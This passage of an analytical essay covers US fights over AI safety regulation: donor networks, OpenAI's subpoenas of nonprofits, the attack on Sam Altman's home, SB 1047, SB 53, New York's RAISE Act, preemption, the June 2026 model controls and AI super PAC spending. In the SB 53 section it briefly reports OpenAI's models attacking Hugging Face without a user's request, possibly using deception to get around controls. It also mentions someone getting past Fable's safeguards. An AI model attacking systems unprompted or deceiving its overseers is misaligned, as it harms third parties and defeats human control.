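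"Covert" is too strong, because Open Philanthropy had published the names and placements of its first 15 fellows, some of whom worked on pandemics rather than AI. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists the cost of the 2022 class as $2,869,940. Still, a list on a donor's website does little to inform a citizen reading a bill that a donor paid one of the people advising on it.

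The programme's successor is the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The same article, written after August 2025, counts nine fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who later introduced a bill that would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Nobody has shown that the fellow influenced the bill, and many China hawks already wanted a similar one.

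Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their views, and lets their host offices direct their work. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Stretton's criticism still holds, because a donor who chooses which subject gets extra staff has influence even if every fellow is independent.

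The same criticism applies to industry. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI fellows in Congress with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, on all subjects. If Weiss-Blatt's $883 million covers about ten years, it comes to some $90 million a year for research and advocacy together. Both sides now also spend money on elections. The pro-AI fund Leading the Future began with more than $100 million, and Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, found large sums coming from the safety side too. No full comparison is possible, because American foundations must list their grants in tax filings while companies can support think tanks without disclosing it, which makes Moskovitz's money easier to trace than Meta's.

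Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI could bring great benefits as well as "unprecedented risks", and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage those risks. Adelstein called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks believed. He added that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, while the donors pay groups to warn about other risks.

Earlier polling poses a serious problem for Sacks's third step, the claim that "propaganda money" had changed American minds. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI, against 39% of Americans. But when the polling firm Ipsos asked a similar question in late 2021, before ChatGPT and nearly all the public campaigning, the figures were 78% and 35%. The gap hardly changed over the years when the campaign supposedly created it.

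The charge returned in September 2026. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported that Coefficient was considering $1 billion for AI and that critics saw a coordinated campaign. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, shifted the focus from Moskovitz to people close to Anthropic. Their money could soon far exceed his. Pirate Wires (2026) estimated that shares in OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to philanthropy could be worth well over $100 billion once the companies went public. Safety groups funded by such gifts would depend on the success of the companies they criticise. Accelerationists could reasonably call that a conflict of interest, although it would give the groups a reason to go easy on AI companies rather than to exaggerate the danger.

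### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI acted on a similar suspicion. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure, and OpenAI thought he might be behind some of the non-profits criticising it, so it subpoenaed them for documents.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Calvin received two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces a post in which Calvin says a sheriff's deputy knocked as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, received a nearly identical demand. It covered everything he had exchanged with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. The Decoder reports that Johnston said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

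Particle News counts at least seven non-profits that received subpoenas. Six had no part in Musk's lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a brief supporting it. The subpoenas covered donors and any communication mentioning Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Several groups denied taking Musk's money, and some reported consequences such as insurers refusing to cover them.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company was defending itself against Musk and wanted to know who was paying critics who had suddenly become active. He said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard practice and that nobody was suing Encode or Calvin. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other rules.

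The lawsuit explains why OpenAI asked about Musk. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the subpoena also demanded all of Encode's documents about SB 53 and the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI". It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed these, since donation records would have revealed a hidden backer. Encode had three employees, and only free legal help spared it fees of thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. Whatever OpenAI intended, a demand like this gives a small group a reason to hesitate before supporting another bill.

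### Does alarm incite violence?

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors say he had kerosene, a lighter and a document that announced a plan to kill Altman, referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and listed other AI executives (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026).

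Two days later Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". He called the attack "the logical outcome" of the message in the title of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, The Verge reported. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, by Garry Tan, argues at length that the attack was "the predictable endpoint" of a lavishly funded ideology.

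Their argument has some force, because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence against them is self-defence. According to The AI Daily Brief, an essay by Jordan Shatal argues that the safety movement has never explained why people who hold this belief should stop at writing articles. Yudkowsky has answered that an attack would not stop AI, and Tan objects that this makes his restraint strategic rather than moral. thezvi's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* replies that writers dwell on the practical argument against violence because nearly everyone already accepts the moral one. It also says that a few people on the safety side need to change how they talk.

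The suspect's motive is less settled than Tan suggests. The document points to fear of extinction, but in July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since psychotic people often build their delusions from ideas around them. He has pleaded not guilty. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were also looking for a young woman who had telephoned his hotel and might have helped him.

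His links to organised groups look weak. Tan calls him a member of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and says he held "six community roles" there. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had no role, attended no events and posted 34 messages in two years on its public server on the chat platform Discord. Both accounts may be accurate, because Discord uses "role" for any tag on a user's account. In one of the 34 messages, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would.

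In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its offices after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to "murder people" there. He had allegedly assaulted a colleague during an argument in which he proposed giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing the following April, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The group had removed him.

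Other attacks fit the theory badly or not at all. In April someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Gibson's eight-year-old son was inside. The police had announced no suspect or motive, but the note suggests a local quarrel over land and power rather than fear of superintelligence. Two days after the firebombing, a man and a woman shot at Altman's house from a car, according to Muir (2026), and less is known about their motive.

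One case can't show how much rhetoric adds to the risk of violence. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want to regulate technology with groups that want to destroy it. He said that ignoring peaceful critics can also feed resentment, citing the Luddites.

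If predicting catastrophe is incitement, Altman and Amodei are also guilty of it, since both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A warning can be both dangerous and true, and then silence would be worse. Speakers have more choice about how they describe particular people than about whether to give such a warning. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit for people entering AI safety, denied that the movement was to blame for the attack but said it had to work actively to prevent radicalisation.

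### Hostility towards accelerationists

Much of this language has been aimed at accelerationists and people at AI companies. Stop AI described its protests as slowing OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". Tan also quotes a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety as saying on camera that people should walk to the laboratories and "burn them down", and a PauseAI leader as saying that an Anthropic researcher "deserves whatever is coming to her". These statements are much closer to incitement than a forecast of extinction is, and people who worry about AI have good reason to condemn them.

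Tan complains that such people portray builders of useful tools as mass murderers. But accelerationists have used the same word. Andreessen calls deaths caused by delaying AI "a form of murder". If Stop AI's phrase is dangerous, so is Andreessen's, because it implies that anyone who slows AI down is a murderer.

Still, he has some grounds for feeling caricatured. Reports often mention that his manifesto lists enemies, but less often that it calls them "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". According to Roytburg's headline, Sacks blamed a "plot" to "brainwash" the public, but the article doesn't quote him using either word. It does quote him on "propaganda money", which is a milder accusation.

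Most investors who put "e/acc" on their profiles would not be happy to see machines replace humanity, though accelerationists are also often pictured that way, and some e/acc writing, including the *Notes*, encourages this view. It is an absurd description of a policy scholar who opposes a licensing bill because she thinks courts could handle the harm. The word "accelerationist" adds to the misunderstanding because terrorism researchers use it for neo-Nazis who hope to hasten society's collapse through violence.

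Sacks is as hard to classify among accelerationists as Amodei is among safety advocates. He opposes nearly every proposal for new AI rules, so critics describe him as indifferent to safety. But he wants developers to be liable when their products cause harm, and he qualified his optimistic August 2025 post by saying that the AI race "could change".

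## What the opposition changed in law

The opponents of AI safety rules won their clearest legal victory in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. They have had less success since. Several states have passed milder safety laws, and Congress has not blocked those laws. In June 2026, an administration that many accelerationists had supported forced two AI models off the market without any new law. It is hard to tell how much the accelerationists caused, because large AI companies often lobbied for the same outcomes and politicians had their own reasons.

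### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

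Before training such a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with any sensitive parts removed. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill forbade release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The bill also required cloud providers to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

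The bill did not require developers to get a licence, so Barkley and Chinault described it poorly when they objected to a "permission slip". Each company assessed its own model, and the attorney general could sue if it did so carelessly. When a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation was $100 million.

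### Prison, open models and start-ups

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator, made the most alarming claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill then required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury is a deliberate lie, as Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, so a developer who made an honest mistake about a model would not have committed it.

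In a letter of August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the better argument that executives would have to swear to uncertain predictions, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less useful. That was a good reason to remove the oath, and Wiener removed it two weeks later. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a group that supported the bill, says that the amended version created no new criminal liability. Y Combinator's claim about prison, already exaggerated when it was made, therefore had no basis in the bill that reached Newsom.

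The claim that SB 1047 would end open models had more merit. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that nobody can shut down a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener said in July that a June amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty applied only to models still in the developer's possession. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) found that it hadn't, because the amendment limited the duty for copies and modified versions but another clause still applied it to "a covered model" without qualification. The August amendments fixed this.

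The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would still have affected open weights more than closed ones. Brookings notes that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and the bill required developers to account for such changes when testing. A court might well have decided that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities was careless, even if selling filtered access to the same model was not. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) predicted in a letter that developers would stop releasing open models in response. That prediction was overstated, because every open model then available fell outside the bill. According to Wiener, no publicly released model in mid-2024 had reached 10^26 operations. The fear of losing future open models was reasonable, and the open-weights letter of July 2026 raised it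 again.

Opponents said most often that the bill would hurt start-ups. Suppose that a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then the main threshold costs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $139 million

and the threshold for fine-tuning costs about $42 million. Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. As evidence, the firm said that many of them had raised more than that from investors, but a company that raises $150 million rarely spends two thirds of it on one training run. The firm also said that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". This was true in the narrow sense that the rule had no minimum in dollars when the firm wrote, but it did have the minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations.

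The August amendments added the $10 million minimum, which no agency could lower. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but not the $100 million threshold. These limits largely address the fear that officials would gradually extend the rules to everyone. Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly, because many build their products on models that larger companies publish or rent out. Andreessen Horowitz warned that start-ups might suddenly lose access if the attorney general had a model shut down.

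The bill's opponents contradicted one another about its reach. Y Combinator wrote that companies outside California would escape the burden and that innovation would therefore leave the state. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill applied to developers with no connection to California, and argued that this violated the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. Wiener replied to both that the bill applied to companies doing business in California. But its definition of a developer does not mention California, so Andreessen Horowitz read the text correctly. The bill was vetoed, so no court decided whether the constitutional argument was sound.

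Wiener also told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred. According to Brookings, the version then before the legislature let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. An August amendment, requested by Anthropic, limited such suits to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. Brookings considers this the amendment that weakened the bill most. It was not the accelerationists' doing, since Anthropic was more sympathetic to the bill than its competitors were.

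### Newsom's reasons

The governor did not accept the accelerationists' argument that existing law was enough. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

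The worry about small models is a reason for a broader law, and no venture capitalist had asked for one. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, a commentator who supported the bill, did not believe the governor really thought it was too narrow, and suspected that lobbying and political calculation were behind the veto.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 exactly a year later gives some support to this suspicion. That law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, places its main duties only on companies with large revenues, and applies whether or not a model is used in a high-risk setting. If covering only the largest models had been his decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. He may have thought size was an acceptable test for a duty to publish documents but a poor one for a law with heavy penalties, though he didn't draw that distinction in his veto message.

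Lobbying is therefore a plausible explanation for the veto, though much of it came from companies that were hardly accelerationist. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Y Combinator and more than 130 founders signed a separate letter. Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which would give any governor a reason to listen to them. Still, he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the preceding 30 days, so the campaign had not persuaded him to reject all AI legislation.

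### The laws that followed

Like SB 1047, SB 53 addresses catastrophes, but it relies on disclosure. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or costly fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
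| Catastrophe in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer publishes a safety framework and must follow it |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Developer describes how it uses outside evaluators |
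| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

A fine of $1 million is trivial for a company as large as Anthropic. But SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one way, because the state can fine a company for failing to publish a required document or for ignoring its own safety framework even if nobody has been hurt. A developer can protect itself by writing a vague framework, or by changing an inconvenient one and publishing its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

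The difference in deadlines understates how much the two bills differ on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the bill covered models that acted without a user's request and raised the risk of serious harm. Since nobody was injured, OpenAI's duty to report the attack under SB 53 probably depends on whether the models used deception to get around its controls and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. While considering SB 53, legislators limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to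 an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The opponents of SB 1047 helped shape SB 53. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, any new bill had to be one he would sign. He sought advice from experts including Li, and SB 53, according to its text, builds on the work of his expert group. The law creates no new regulator, and smaller developers have much lighter duties. But it rejects Andreessen Horowitz's arguments that regulation should begin only when a product reaches consumers and that existing laws against cyberattacks and weapons were sufficient.

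New York's RAISE Act shrank in much the same way. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. In her memorandum, she said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which resembles Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that SB 1047 was "troublingly vague". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

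The final act follows California's closely but is stricter in places. Developers have only 72 hours to disclose an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Accelerationists most fear an agency that can write rules, since it can add duties without a vote of the legislature. So the pressure on Hochul weakened the act but did not produce the one they would have written. The industry later spent heavily against the act's sponsor in an election.

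Illinois's SB 315 is of the same narrower type, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI may have come to accept safety duties, or may have preferred similar mild laws in several states to the risk of a harsher one. Disclosure laws have spread further than the main alternative, a right to compute. Montana appears to be the only state with a general right of that kind, while large developers face transparency duties in the states where many of them work or sell.

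### Why preemption failed

Accelerationists who lose in one state can try to get Congress to override state AI laws nationwide. Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject even if it passes no rules of its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding.

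Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called the idea a "learning period" and told a House committee that contradictory state rules would devastate "Little Tech", meaning start-ups. The RealClearPolicy opinion article *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (2025) warned that more than 1,000 state bills were pending and that start-ups could not keep track of them. Both had a point about laws on hiring or consumer protection, which can apply to small companies. But most pending bills never pass, and no state had yet enacted a law like SB 53.

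On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, although the mood in Washington had seemed favourable to it. Sam Altman had urged senators to regulate AI in 2023, but R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes a hearing two years later at which he took a different position and Senator Ted Cruz and many colleagues made beating China a priority.

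That vote makes the opposition look more united than it was, because the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it once it was certain to lose. Cruz, its main advocate, had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians. After she withdrew from the deal, Cruz voted with the majority.

AI safety advocates opposed the moratorium, but they didn't defeat it by themselves. Accelerationists had tried to block every kind of state AI law at once, which united opponents who otherwise agreed on little. State officials of both parties disliked losing power. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, by Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, state legislators from around the country warned about deepfakes, lost jobs and the exploitation of workers and consumers. Senators could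 reject the moratorium for any of these reasons without believing that AI might escape human control.

President Trump then pursued part of the same aim on his own, through an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order could not repeal state laws, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened states with the loss of broadband money. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The order may have made her more willing to weaken the act, but she had other reasons to do so, including the industry's objections and the convenience of matching California. Her agreement with the legislature came too soon after the order to tell how much the order influenced her.

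The order has not produced a national standard either. In March 2026 the administration published a nonbinding framework to guide Congress. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, McGarry (2026) welcomed it as an answer to "heavy-handed" state laws. The framework proposed preempting state laws, opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and endorsed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. The James Madison Institute called its approach to innovation essentially what free-market groups had been proposing for years, and those groups had plainly influenced the document.

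By June, supporters of preemption had scaled back their aims. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that combined preemption with federal measures on AI. The three-year term compares with ten years in the House's 2025 version and five in the failed compromise. Meanwhile, the states have partly solved the problem that preemption was meant to address. New York copied much of California's law, so a large developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and follows a good published framework can satisfy most of the requirements in both states.

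### The controls of June 2026

In the same month, the administration turned from opposing state rules to restricting particular models. The Commerce Department's export controls kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market from June 12 to July 1. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

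Many of the people who objected had wanted Trump to deregulate. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which executives at frontier AI companies called the improvised controls more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The industry had donated heavily to Trump, expecting him to leave AI alone, and some of its executives now wanted a formal framework.

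Their complaint makes sense on commercial grounds alone. Biden's main requirement for large models was to report on them, and a company can plan for a report. It can't plan for an order to withdraw a product that customers already use. If the two models accounted for a tenth of Anthropic's sales, their 19-day absence would have cost, at the company's August sales rate,

$65 billion × 0.1 × 19/365 ≈ $340 million

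This is more than 13 times Astral Codex Ten's $25 million estimate for testing a leading model. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz warned that businesses might suddenly lose a model because California's attorney general had it shut down. Two years later, the federal government suddenly cut Anthropic's customers off from a model, and it did not need SB 1047 to do so.

Civil-liberties groups objected for a different reason. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. Their criticism was partly about the Pentagon's separate actions against Anthropic after the two disagreed over military uses of AI. A government that punishes a company for its views can use safety as an excuse, and a published legal standard would make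 that harder. Londono, who works on technology policy at the free-market Cato Institute, had already warned in May that an administration that met every advance in AI with panic and heavier regulation hardly had a policy.

An October 2026 article in the journal Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system. A company can legally refuse to take part in the voluntary framework, but it has seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, so it has a strong reason to wait for officials to approve a release. Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that refuses, which nobody has yet tested publicly. A normal licensing law would tell applicants what they had to prove. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information, so outsiders can't easily judge it by its rules.

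Accelerationists probably contributed to the June order by defeating clearer rules, because a government without a suitable statute had to use whatever powers it already had. However, it isn't clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the order. Anthropic's models had become much better at hacking, someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and federal officials would have had the same export powers whatever California did. The administration's hostility to Anthropic may also have played a part. The episode does refute the assumption that a government which rejects safety legislation will leave developers alone.

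### From a proposed ban to a federal bargain

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike SB 1047, it would allow prison sentences for developers, of up to 20 years for some violations.

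Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman answered in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They object that the pause has no fixed end and that the bill would give the new department too much power over computing and speech. They also cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Whether a pause is worth the risk to that investment also depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the pause would reduce the danger.

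The opposition's cleverest objection, from R Street Institute, is that Sanders also wants the public to own half of the frontier AI companies and share their profits through a national fund, and there will be less profit to share if the companies may develop less. The two goals are in real tension, but someone can hold both, just as a government can tax a chemical firm's existing products and ban it from making nerve gas. R Street also suggests that the true purpose of the bills may be government control over AI. Its only evidence is this tension, and Sanders could simply care more about safety than about revenue.

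The prospect of a ban does not seem to have made Republican leaders more interested in milder rules. In two television interviews on September 13, the day after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development, warned about China and said that the companies had a responsibility to make their products safe, Saunders reports. This was close to Sacks's position. But Kevin Hassett, another Trump official, said that the administration was studying a kill switch, the feature that had made SB 1047 unpopular with open-source developers. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, also rejected a moratorium but wanted the federal government to play "a much bigger role."

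Johnson's party did move one AI bill that week, the Ratepayer Protection Act. It would make state regulators consider charging data centres that need at least 100 megawatts for the full cost of the equipment built to supply them with electricity. A House committee had approved it 52–0. Regulators could still refuse if they explained why, so the bill required little more than a hearing. Saunders thinks it advanced because households can see their stake in electricity bills without taking a side on superintelligence.

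The Cato Institute was meanwhile prepared to accept a federal law if it replaced the "patchwork" of state laws. On that condition, Londono (2026) wrote in October in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a framework for frontier AI proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, could benefit consumers and industry. People who want stricter rules may also prefer Congress to the states. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should act, and act decisively, because AI is so important to national security and foreign relations. They agree with Cato only that Congress should set the rules, since a decisive law would put very different duties on developers than a light one.

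After the midterm elections, Londono (2026) observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members of the next Congress wanted heavy regulation, but that any bill would have to survive Trump's veto. He saw this as an opening for a light-touch law. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so the Sanders–Casar bill has almost no chance while Trump is president. Casar seems to have adjusted. In November, according to the magazine Reason, he named a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

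The veto also limits what accelerationists can get. They need Congress to pass preemption, and Democrats have little reason to give up California's and New York's laws for a weaker federal one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, although a federal standard is possible. If the two sides can't agree, the state laws already in force will remain, and New York's will take effect on January 1.

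## Elections and public opinion

Opponents of AI regulation who defeat one bill may face another after the next election, so in August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These American political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The launch announcement, published in Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), put the initial commitments at more than $100 million. The network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and anyone who supported them. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would follow Sacks's position on regulation and back friendly candidates in both parties.

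Four people supplied 93% of the $80.8 million raised. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. These figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the researcher Molly White's database of election filings. Sacks's complaint that a few rich donors finance the safety movement applies at least as well to the movement's opponents.

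The network's main legislative goal is a federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Two of its committees divide their spending by party, with Think Big spending on Democratic candidates and American Mission on Republican ones. A third, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, campaigns on issues and doesn't have to name its donors. The founders copied this structure from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as amassing a huge fund, punishing candidates who want unwelcome regulation and rewarding allies in both parties.

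### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose to punish Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins. Think Big, a group in Leading the Future's network, spent $8.2 million against him, essentially all the network's spending on attacks. An early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to NPR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), carried by WYSU.

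The attack brought Bores rich allies. Public First, a rival network that supports safety laws, spent $13.2 million on his behalf, and a committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen added $3.3 million. His supporters outspent Leading the Future by two to one, but on June 23, 2026, he finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. Lasher had 39% when the race was called, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

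The result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI safety laws, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too. He also campaigned on AI safety, yet the network did not attack him. He had other advantages, including a February endorsement from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*. Jewish Insider describes the candidates' views on Israel as a key focus of the race. NPR's report suggests that the heavy advertising mainly made Bores better known in a crowded field, in which case the attack may have helped him.

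But Leading the Future may not have cared much which Democrat won. White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, and that a major purpose of such spending was "sending a message to other candidates". A legislator thinking of sponsoring a safety bill may notice only that Bores sponsored one, faced an $8 million attack and lost. Nobody has shown that any legislator gave up a bill for this reason. Bores, by contrast, said his opponents had learned "just how ready people are to push back".

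### The committees for safety laws

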